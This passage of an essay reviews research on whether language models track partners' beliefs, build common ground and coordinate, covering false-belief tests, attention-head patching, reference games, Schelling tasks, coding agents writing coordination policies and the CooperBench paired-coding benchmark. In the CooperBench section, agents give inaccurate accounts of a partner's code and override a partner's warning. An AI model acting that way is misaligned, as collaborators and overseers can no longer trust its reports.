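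Record covers only pretraining, so later training might supply a motive that text doesn't. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) found that models with only pretraining mostly did worse on a range of theory-of-mind tests than models also trained with human feedback. They suggest that this further training rewards cooperative communication. The models also differed in size and in how the researchers put the questions to them, so the result is only an early hint. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) take up Tomasello's theory more directly. They built simple simulated worlds in which an artificial agent can learn from a partner, including one based on experiments where the two swap roles. The partners are scripts, however, so an agent could do well by treating its partner as a complicated object.

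Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, proposes that developers who want human-like AI should study how biological agents evolved. In his account, the human line went through increasingly complex kinds of agent, and shared agency, which people coordinate through language, came last. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, describes the basic kind of agent as a feedback system that pursues a goal, decides how to reach it in the current situation, and checks whether its actions are working.

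If that order matters, a pretrained model lacks something more basic than experience with partners, because it has no goal of its own to share. A harness supplies the feedback loop, but the goal is usually the user's.

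## Can models work out what a partner believes?

Ana could warn Ben about the loose stair only because she realised that he didn't know about it. Tracking what a partner knows is the first mark of joint activity, and researchers have tested language models on it more than on any other. Most of their tests derive from the kind of false-belief task that the Nicaraguan homesigners failed.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, use a version of the task about a food truck. Alice sees a truck selling tacos on Elm Avenue, decides to get a plate later, and drives on until she can't see it any more. Then Bob, who owns the truck, moves it to Juniper Lane, where it stays. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck. The right answer is Elm Avenue, because she last saw it there.

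In the true-belief control, Alice watches Bob move the truck before she drives away, so the right answer is Juniper Lane. Without this control, a model could get full marks by always naming the first street in the story, without tracking what Alice believes.

### How the tests got harder

Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Keller and Eisenmann recount that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make models fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, didn't recognise that the person would now see the popcorn.

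James Strachan and colleagues compared models with adults on a range of tests and found that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the tests too. So a model's failure on an altered story doesn't by itself show that it solves these tasks differently from people.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to generate stories in which characters enter, leave, pass on messages and move objects, and searched for the stories that were hardest for models. On these, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to zero. The 9% is evidence of serious gaps in GPT-4o's abilities, but it doesn't measure how often the model would go wrong in an ordinary story, because the search selected hard cases.

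### How recent models score

The plain false-belief task is now too easy to tell good models apart. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports perfect scores for GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1, including on questions about what one character thinks another believes. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 estimated a probability of about 100% that a character would look in the object's old location. Information about the true location did not affect its estimate, whereas GPT-4o's answers were erratic.

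De Haan and colleagues also wrote new alterations in Ullman's style, because the published ones might have been in newer models' training data. The models passed most of them. In one alteration, Jake puts toys into a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake now believes the box contains shoes, but it changed its answer when asked why.

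Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of alteration. In an example of one kind, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower was on top of the furniture rather than inside it, so Adu would presumably see where it was when walking in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

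Stories with more people in them are harder. In a first-order question, the model has to say where Amy thinks the cake is, and in a fourth-order one, where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the long question can be as easy as the short one. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event answers both questions. The paper therefore counts the separate events needed to work out what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. On an older benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions labelled fourth-order needed four separate events.

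You et al. wrote new stories in which every layer of belief depends on a different event, and gave them to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models answered directly, average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20% on fourth-order ones. With extended thinking, fourth-order accuracy was 60.5%. People scored about 9% on fourth- and fifth-order questions, but unlike the models, they couldn't reread the stories.

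Accuracy rose again, to 83.2% at fourth order, when the model only wrote down who had witnessed what and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from those notes. So a harness can do part of the belief tracking. The models' notes were the weak point, since the program answered a subset of questions perfectly when the researchers supplied correct notes.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than non-reasoning counterparts on theory-of-mind tests, and that more reasoning effort could lower the scores of some OpenAI models. The test format may have been part of the problem, because DeepSeek-R1 did much better on one test when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

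A partner's beliefs also change as the work goes on. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a belief should change. For example, if Noor believes her cappuccino contains oat milk, tasting almonds in the foam is a good reason to change her mind, but merely noticing a carton of almond milk nearby is not. The models tested were all open-weight or older. The best correctly judged whether a cue was sufficient in 86% of cases and picked the right resulting belief in 75%, while three graduate students scored about 94% on both. The models tended to treat any striking clue as enough. A model that does this with a real partner will assume the partner has worked something out when they have only had a hint of it.

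A model can also answer correctly while being confused about who knows what. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list every relevant belief of every character in a story. The best model scored about 62% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented beliefs. The models had the most difficulty deciding which facts each character had access to. However, some of the errors may be disagreements between two models, because another language model wrote most of the reference lists. The researchers had first checked that model's work against human annotations of 21 stories.

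### Answering questions and acting on the answers

Literal theory of mind means predicting what others think or do, and functional theory of mind means adapting to them. Someone carrying a wardrobe with a partner needs the functional kind, because they have to notice, without being asked, that their partner's beliefs matter and adjust what they do.

Hints of a gap appear even within question-answering. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6-Luna, a small, cheap model, scored 85% on a set of stories about beliefs but only 50% on SimpleToM, a benchmark in which models also predict and judge what the characters do. SimpleToM's questions have two options each, so guessing would give 50%.

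*Position* measures the functional kind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing as well as possible against its particular partner:

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best possible play, and $T$ is the number of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock earns a point every round. Random play earns nothing on average, so its regret is 1. Over a hundred rounds against opponents that never changed their move, Llama-2 70B predicted the next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97, close to that of random play.

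That model dates from 2023, and newer ones do much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, against a computerised employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employer learns from the employee's choices and anticipates how the employee will react. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, it adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and did better than people.

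GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round as the employee, significantly fewer than people did. When the researchers had it predict the employer's move first and based its choice on that prediction, it earned 27.8, about as many as people. It could apparently make useful predictions but didn't use them unprompted. Earnings are an imperfect measure of belief tracking, though, because the same procedure also raised Gemini's earnings, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

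The most direct comparison between answering questions about beliefs and acting to change them comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026). In a reversal of the usual false-belief task, the model had to produce specified beliefs in other people. For example, it might have to make Liam think that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The model could move objects and send people from room to room, but it couldn't persuade them by talking. One solution is to bring Liam and Ava into the break room, send Liam out, and then send Ava elsewhere. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story that leads to the same beliefs and asked the model about those beliefs.

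Their results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs work out as follows:

| | Answered all the questions correctly | Brought about all the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 did worst of the four models on the questions, but it was by far the best at acting and the only model to outperform the human participants. It also succeeded at 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that training models as agents may make them better at problems that call for action. The story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, affected the human participants less than the models.

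A question-and-answer score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a model will do with a partner. The task is still much simpler than working with someone, because the characters have beliefs but no plans of their own, and they go wherever the model sends them.

### What happens inside the model

Sahin and colleagues wanted to know how a model gets the food-truck question right. It might have machinery for reasoning about minds, it might have memorised how such stories go, or it might use something more general, such as a way of telling whether any record is out of date. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model whose 48 layers contain 1,920 attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one.

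To find out which heads matter, they used causal patching, in which researchers transplant one component's output from one run of the model into another. With the food truck, it works like this:

1. The model reads a source story in which the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice is away. The right answer is Elm Avenue. The researchers save the output of one head at the last token.
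2. The model reads a target story in which the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. The right answer is again Elm Avenue.
3. The model reads the target story once more, but with the saved output in place of that head's own.
4. The researchers measure how far the model's preference shifts towards Juniper Lane.

If the head carries the answer "Elm Avenue", the transplant should change nothing, because both stories have that answer. But if it carries something like "her belief is out of date", the model should now treat Alice as having missed the move in the target story, and send her to Juniper Lane. That was the wrong answer in both stories, so the head can't simply have copied it from the source. The score for a head is

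$$s = \big[f^{*}(\text{Juniper}) - f^{*}(\text{Elm})\big] - \big[f(\text{Juniper}) - f(\text{Elm})\big]$$

where $f$ is the model's raw score for an answer before the transplant and $f^{*}$ is its raw score afterwards.

The heads with high scores were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues say these heads track *divergence*, their term for a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. They then used pairs of stories that differed in the answer but not in whether Alice's belief was out of date. These pairs picked out a largely different group of heads, in layers 36 to 46, which retrieve the answer. When the stories differed in both ways, adding the two sets of scores predicted the heads' effects with a correlation of 0.98.

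The same tests can be run without asking about anyone's beliefs. In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the model has to identify where the truck is in the picture. In the Python version, a program either makes *b* a copy of a list *a*, so *b* keeps the old values when *a* changes, or makes *b* a second name for *a*, so *b* changes too. A copied list, an old photograph and an outdated belief all still reflect an earlier state, though they have little else in common.

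All three tasks relied largely on the same heads. Sahin and colleagues correlated the divergence scores of all 1,920 heads across the tasks, counting negative scores as zero. The correlation was 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photograph and code, and 0.76 between belief and photograph. Somewhat surprisingly, the belief task was more similar to the task about Python variables than to the one about photographs.

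The same heads could do different things in each task and still produce a correlation, so Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the signal transfers. They took 22 divergence heads, measured the average difference in their outputs between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added this difference to the same heads' outputs while the model read about Alice. The model's answer shifted by 23.2 points on its raw scale, compared with a random change of the same size. The corresponding difference from belief stories shifted it by 20.9 points, and the one from Python code by 15.6. Subtracting the differences instead of adding them shifted the answer the other way.

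Transfer was weaker in other directions. On photograph questions, the signal from code had only 23% of the effect of the signal from photographs. The three tasks therefore share a component but aren't interchangeable.

The signal seems to work partly by changing where the later heads attend. When the researchers removed it from false-belief stories, those heads attended more to the truck's current location than to the old one. This fits with Nikhil Prakash and colleagues' finding that models look up a character's belief by matching a label on the stored information with the same label at the point where the model uses that information to answer the question. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) likewise reports that models store beliefs about beliefs in the same slot as simple beliefs.

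### Does this count as understanding minds?

If the model handles Alice in the same way as a photograph, one could conclude that it doesn't understand minds at all. It may then "know" about her belief only in the way a programmer knows which variables are out of date. Some people can reason correctly about an outdated photograph but not about a false belief. The four homesigners all knew what a photo would show after the scene had changed, but all wrongly predicted which plate of cookies the newcomer would choose. In brain imaging studies, one region also appears to respond more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though researchers dispute how to interpret this.

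The alternative is that understanding minds is built from general parts, and this is one of them. To answer the food-truck question, a model has to work out that Alice missed the move, recognise that her belief is out of date, and retrieve the old location. The last two steps are much the same for a photograph. The first step needs some grasp of minds because people, unlike photographs, see things, look away and hear news from friends. Prakash and colleagues found a signal for whether one character can observe another's actions, which then controls whether a change enters the first character's belief.

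The second reading seems more plausible as a general view of minds, since people presumably don't need a separate mechanism for every kind of outdated record. But the experiment gives it only limited support, because it doesn't show that the model has the other parts. The food-truck story states outright that Alice can't see the truck, so the model has little to work out in the earlier step. In a real job, nobody writes down what a partner has missed. Noor's almond milk and Adu's flower are harder cases because the model has to judge what a person would conclude or notice before it can use a signal for outdated beliefs.

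The study also covers only three story templates, each with a single change. Sahin and colleagues repeated only some of the analyses in a second model, Gemma-2-27B, and much larger models may work differently. The researchers leave open whether the models have additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

### Why a rival needs this too

How a model uses its knowledge of a partner's beliefs may matter more to the partner than how it tracks those beliefs. In the inspection game, the employee does well by working out when the employer won't inspect, and the employer does well by anticipating this. Each tracks the other closely, but they have no shared goal. Negotiators can also read each other accurately and still fail to reach a deal.

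Belief tracking can also be one-sided, but partners need to know some things together, and testing that takes a different kind of game. Knowing what Ben doesn't know about the stair gives Ana a reason to speak only if she wants him to get down safely. Someone who wanted him to fall would need the same knowledge but would keep quiet.

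## Can models reach a shared understanding with a new partner?

Two people working on a task can build up common ground quickly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, recorded eight pairs of students doing this in about 25 minutes. The students in each pair sat on either side of a screen, each with the same twelve cards showing tangrams, black silhouettes that look vaguely like people or animals but have no agreed names. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. They did six rounds, each with a new order.

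In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, it was just "the ice skater". Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Directors also needed fewer words as a round went on, since a figure is easier to pick out when few are left. But this saving shrank from 4.6 words per position in the first round to 0.4 in the last, which suggests that by then the pairs were relying on names they had already agreed. (Not all of the words described figures. As *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) points out, directors in this version also have to say where each figure goes.)

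Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain how a pair arrives at such a name. The speaker presents a description, and the listener has to accept it before the two move on. The listener can accept by saying "okay" or by letting the speaker continue. A listener who isn't sure can say "uh" or repeat part of the description as a question, and the speaker then expands or replaces the description. Both are responsible for making sure the listener understands. With a book, by contrast, the writer does all the describing, and a language model in pretraining is in the reader's position.

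In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, people who overheard the whole conversation but couldn't speak matched the figures less accurately than the matchers did. Zhengxiang Wang and colleagues later gave transcripts of such conversations to models that can process images. The models did much worse than human overhearers and, unlike them, didn't improve from round to round. So being an onlooker can't fully explain the models' difficulties.

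### A description that never gets shorter

Models can also take part in the conversation themselves. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match twelve pictures of baskets, instead of tangrams, by text chat over four rounds. The study included 32 pairs of people, 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 models and 39 mixed pairs.

The human pairs got 80% of the baskets right in the first round and over 90% in the last, while using fewer and fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and another called one "the one we worked hard on last time", which only those two partners could understand. The model pairs started higher, at 92.2%, but fell to 76.6% by the last round. They used around 1,400 words in every round, about three times as many as the human pairs used in their first round.

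The length alone doesn't show that the models lacked common ground. People shorten their descriptions because talking takes effort, and two models have much less reason to be brief. The falling accuracy is more serious. Model directors sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, or described the wrong basket altogether.

Length also matters when the partner is human, because a person has to read everything the model writes. One person directing a model adopted the model's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket, and by the fourth round had shortened the description to a front-facing rabbit with feet. The model still mentioned the red eyes as well in its reply. When a model directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped steeply. One person spent two rounds asking careful questions to tell two similar baskets apart, but in round three the model described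 a cat-shaped basket instead.

People rated human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 out of 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, and mostly rated model partners below 3. Many people matching for a model just replied "got it", and the few who asked questions soon stopped. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from people giving up on their partner.

GPT-5.2 also checked its understanding at the wrong times. The prompt suggested confirming when necessary, but the model confirmed almost everything. Omar Shaikh and colleagues had found the opposite fault in logs of ordinary conversations with assistants, where models did far less than people to make sure the two sides understood each other. In both cases, how much the models check doesn't seem to depend on whether the partner needs it.

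Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground. That may be too strong, because they had switched off the model's reasoning to get quick replies. In follow-up runs with reasoning on, model pairs got 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets right in the last round, about as many as people did. Zeng and colleagues discount this because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 right has little room to improve. They did only one or two runs of each kind, however, and the models still used more than 1,100 words a round.

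A few runs paired GPT-5.2 with a different model, and these went badly. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy in the last round was 50% whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 62.5% when one model directed and 8.3% when the other did. These are too few runs to rank the pairings, but they suggest that a model works more easily with a copy of itself than with a different model.

### Giving the same wrong answer twice

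Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, looked more closely at how such conversations fail. They ran 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o, by now an old model, on four kinds of puzzle in which each partner lacked something the other had:

| Task | What separated the partners | Solved | Solved with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | One saw the target sequence, the other placed the symbols | 34% | 46% |
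| Map | One saw the map, the other moved | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | One could place only X, the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Each saw a picture with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |
| All tasks | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

People solve roughly 78 to 96% of comparable tangram tasks, though the formats differ too much for an exact comparison.

Failed conversations differed most from successful ones in how the pair used feedback. The models ignored feedback from the puzzle or from each other at some point in 78.5% of the failures, but only 21.5% of the successes. One pair submitted a sequence of symbols, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the first one again. Another pair had one square left to fix on the grid and decided the checking tool must be broken.

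The models also gave in too easily. A GPT-4o agent would sometimes drop a correct answer because its partner disagreed, whereas people working together tend to rely too much on their own point of view. This kind of agreement can look like acceptance, but the partner can't tell from it whether the description worked.

Hernandez and Wilson then wrote instructions to address the failures they had seen. They told both models never to resubmit a failed answer, to change strategy after two failures, to admit uncertainty, and to describe things by several distinguishing features. This raised the overall success rate to 70.5% in 200 new conversations. The gain for any single task could be due to chance. They didn't compare these instructions with a general instruction to be careful, so we can't tell how much the specific advice mattered. Still, the improvement suggests that GPT-4o could do some of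 these things but didn't do them unprompted.

It is less clear how much of the remaining failure comes from difficulty working with a partner. A model that misreads a picture of a tangram will describe it badly to any partner, and PARLEY doesn't test whether one model can solve the puzzle alone when it sees everything.

### Choosing the same word without talking

Common ground also lets people coordinate when they can't talk. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock, because each expects the other to think of it. The clock is a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), an option that stands out to everyone involved as the one to choose.

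Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a game on this idea, called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. In one scenario, a model plays a tailor and a copy of it plays a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order, and they win if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

- **Each knows the other's profession.** "Fabric" suits the tailor and "scalpel" suits the surgeon, and neither has a better claim. "Stitches" belongs to both trades, so both should choose it.
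- **Only the tailor knows the other's profession.** The surgeon has no idea who the partner is, and so has no reason to look for a word that suits a tailor. But the surgeon does know that the partner knows about the surgery. Both should choose "scalpel", which means that the tailor has to ignore two words that fit tailoring.
- **Neither knows the other's profession.** Each player's own trade is now useless as a guide, because the partner can't take it into account. Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", the word that has nothing to do with either trade.

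In every version, each player learns from the prompt what the other knows, so a model only has to keep its own knowledge separate from its partner's.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios like this one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to perfect when both players knew each other's profession and when only one did. When neither knew, it had trouble unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models chose the expected word in fewer than half the games even when both players knew each other's profession, and typically in 20 to 30% of games when only one did.

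In most of these failures, models treated private knowledge as shared. In one game where the surgeon didn't know who the partner was, the model playing the tailor reasoned that "the surgeon knows I'm a tailor" and chose "fabric". When neither player knew the other's profession, models usually chose the word related to their own trade, as if the partner could see why it mattered. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

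Gemini's success is somewhat less impressive than it looks because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the intended answers depend partly on which words it associates with which trade. Most of the models that did badly were small, at 1 to 31 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence about other leading models. When nobody knows anything, "stitches" is a reasonable choice as well as "bicycle", because it is the one word connected to two of the others. Without results from human players, we can't tell which people would choose.

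Another problem is that each model played only with a copy of itself. Two copies tend to make the same associations and the same mistakes, so they can match without either taking the other into account.

### Practising with copies and playing with strangers

Researchers who train game-playing programs know this problem well. A program's *policy* is its rule for what to do in each situation. In *self-play*, a policy practises with copies of itself, and in *cross-play*, researchers pair policies that were developed separately. *Zero-shot coordination* means doing well in cross-play without having practised together.

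Suppose two players get a point whenever they pull the same one of four identical levers. A pair that practises together will settle on a lever and then score every time. But if we mix players from different pairs, they will match only a quarter of the time on average. The chimpanzees with the puzzle box had similar trouble with new partners.

For a game with two roles, A and B, the scores can be written like this:

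$$\text{self-play} = J(\pi_1^A, \pi_1^B), \qquad \text{cross-play} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B) + J(\pi_2^A, \pi_1^B)\right]$$

$J$ is the average score, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are separately developed policies that each cover both roles. With the levers, self-play gives 1 and cross-play averages 0.25. A large gap between the two scores means a policy relies on habits that only its own copies share.

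Earlier methods tried to prevent such habits from forming. One of them, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game during training. Because the four levers are interchangeable, a player trained this way can't learn to prefer the second one. If one lever were a different colour, though, two such players could both learn to choose it. But someone has to identify the symmetries beforehand, which is hard in a complicated game.

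### Programs written for an unknown partner

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) instead had language models write the policies as computer code. Each model got the rules of a game and up to two hours to write and improve a program that would play it. The researchers told each model that its program would play with independently written partners and shouldn't rely on private conventions. The model could test its program only in self-play and never saw the programs from other runs. Once play began, the program ran without help from the model.

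Chirra and colleagues used three cooperative games. In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare dishes in a kitchen where often only one of them can see the recipe. In Yokai, players move face-down cards around to group them by colour, with few chances to look at the cards or give hints. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to play them in order, using a limited number of hints. These are some of the cross-play scores between programs from separate runs of the same model:

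| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, partner can show the recipe by cooking | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Overcooked V2, partners must work out signals during play | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, sixteen cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Hanabi | 24.4 | 19.4 | 19.5 |

The Overcooked rows show results for the smaller of the two kitchens of each type. In the kitchen where partners have to work out signals, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their own copies but −81 with separately trained partners (serving the wrong dish loses points). Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 and 172 respectively, so they did almost as well with unfamiliar partners.

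GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 beat every earlier method in all the versions of Overcooked V2 and Yokai that Chirra and colleagues tested. In the version of Yokai where players can forget cards, both also scored higher than the 5.7 reported for pairs of people, though the human figure comes from only 25 games. Weaker models did worse. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.7 in one version of Yokai, just below the 4.8 scored by Other-Play, an earlier method.

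Programs by different models also worked well together, and Astra and Fable were the strongest pair. Pairing different models is a better test than pairing two runs of one model, but it is imperfect because all these models learned from much the same kind of text and may tend to produce the same ideas. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that people also rely on shared background when they coordinate with strangers.

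Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, and the programs also did well in two kitchens that the researchers designed themselves. In one of these, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 when paired with their own copies and 31 when paired with separately trained agents, while Claude Opus 5.5's programs scored 67 and 69.

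Hanabi was harder, perhaps because a player has to keep revising beliefs about hidden cards over a long series of hints, which is difficult to write as code. Hanabi players often agree beforehand on what hints will mean, and Chirra and colleagues tried giving the models a written set of such conventions. They paired the programs with a bot that follows the same conventions and scores about 21 with itself. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with it when the model hadn't been given the conventions and 20.3 when it had. The earlier methods scored below 6 with the bot. A neural network trained with guidance from the models' programs scored about 24 in cross-play, close to the best earlier methods, and about 22 with the bot.

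These results look very different from the basket results. This may be because the coding models had time to think and test, whereas GPT-5.2 had to answer at once with its reasoning off. It may also be because the coding models are newer. Earlier work found that models of GPT-5.2's generation wrote policies that coordinated poorly even in simple games. So the basket results may not hold for current models, although a program that does well in a kitchen doesn't show that the model that wrote it would do well in a conversation.

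### What can a program written in advance share?

Some of the programs do something quite like Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's presentation and acceptance. Two of them allow for the possibility that a message sent was not understood. In the first, by Claude Fable 5.1, the player who can see the recipe signals it by placing markers on counters, and tries a different pattern if the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or starts on the wrong ingredient. In the second, by GPT-6 Astra, if the cook's partner changes the signal after cooking has begun, the cook can treat the change as a correction and put the unwanted dish aside.

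The code is good evidence that the models could foresee how a stranger might misunderstand and plan how to respond. But the model isn't there during the game when the cook adds the wrong ingredient. The program can respond only in ways the model thought of beforehand, so these games don't show how the model itself would deal with a partner who did something unexpected.

The programs also pass one of the tests that could distinguish a partner from a tool, because they don't simply repeat with a newcomer what worked before. But the instructions given to the models can explain this behavior. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with copies of themselves, but whose scores dropped more with strangers. The same models could write either kind of program, depending on the objective they were given.

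The games can't distinguish a shared goal from a private one either, because both players always receive the same score. A program that treats its partner only as a tool can still raise its own score by sending clear signals and adapting to what the partner is doing. In one kitchen, Claude Opus 5's program normally waits for its partner to start the dish, because only the partner can see the recipe. If the partner does nothing for long enough, the program starts cooking alone.

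## Do capable models work well together?

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pairs language-model agents that have to deal with each other as they work, as people who work together do. The models that wrote the cooking programs did not have to do this.

Each of their 652 tasks is to add two new features to an existing open-source program. Each agent gets the description of one feature and never sees the other's. It works on its own copy of the program, so it can't see its partner's edits either. It can send a message at any time, which appears in its partner's next prompt. When both agents have finished, the researchers merge the two copies and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all of them.

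The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure the features were compatible. But they also chose features that affect the same parts of the program. In 77% of the tasks, even the researchers' separate solutions conflict, changing the same stretch of code in different ways. An agent that ignores its partner will therefore often write code that conflicts with its partner's.

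For comparison, one agent also built both features alone. The solo–pair gap is the difference between the two success rates. It is more informative about collaboration than the pair's success rate, because a model that is bad at programming will do badly in both conditions.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
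| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the two best models' success rate in pairs as 25%, about half the solo rate. The drop in their counts is slightly smaller, with these pairs solving 55 to 58% as many tasks as the same model did alone.

The models' trouble lay mainly in working with each other. Splitting a job may make it harder for anyone, since a single agent never has to merge anything, but in the later conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time.

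### Agreeing on where but not on what

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' actions. After a plain merge, 20.4% of GPT-5's tasks succeeded with messages, compared with 13.9% without. When the researchers also repaired simple conflicts automatically, the success rate was 27.9% with or without messages. Apparently the messages mostly prevented conflicts that a program could have fixed.

In one of the failures, two agents talked a lot and still missed the important point. Jinja, a tool for generating web pages from templates, has a function that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines of code.

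1. The agents exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in all, mostly about which lines each would edit.
2. The first agent mentioned that its option should be off unless the user turned it on. The second agent never confirmed this.
3. To avoid a conflict, the second agent set out to put *both* options into its own copy.
4. It then reported that the first agent's option was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

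The tangram players wouldn't normally have moved on at step 2, because a description had to be accepted before it counted. Here the first agent presented the default, and the conversation went back to line numbers before anyone accepted the default.

The instructions may have contributed to this. Khatua and colleagues told the agents to share exact line ranges and avoid overlapping edits, but said much less about agreeing on what the code should do. They had added these instructions after vague messages led to conflicts, and agents that shared a plan in their first message did have fewer conflicts (29% against 52%). Giving notice is the fifth mark of joint activity, but the instructions required a final status message before stopping, so the agents' notices aren't evidence that they would give notice unprompted.

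The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, where one agent had clearly said what it was doing but its partner carried on as if it weren't. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes an example. One agent warned that the merge would go wrong if its partner added both a section heading and the first agent's own piece of code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece. Its version of the piece was incorrect and ended up in the merged program.

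Stanford HAI comments that a human colleague would be very unlikely to do this, because it would be insulting. That may be true, but the agent wasn't necessarily indifferent to its partner. It may have thought that two copies with the same text would merge cleanly, much like the second agent in the Jinja task.

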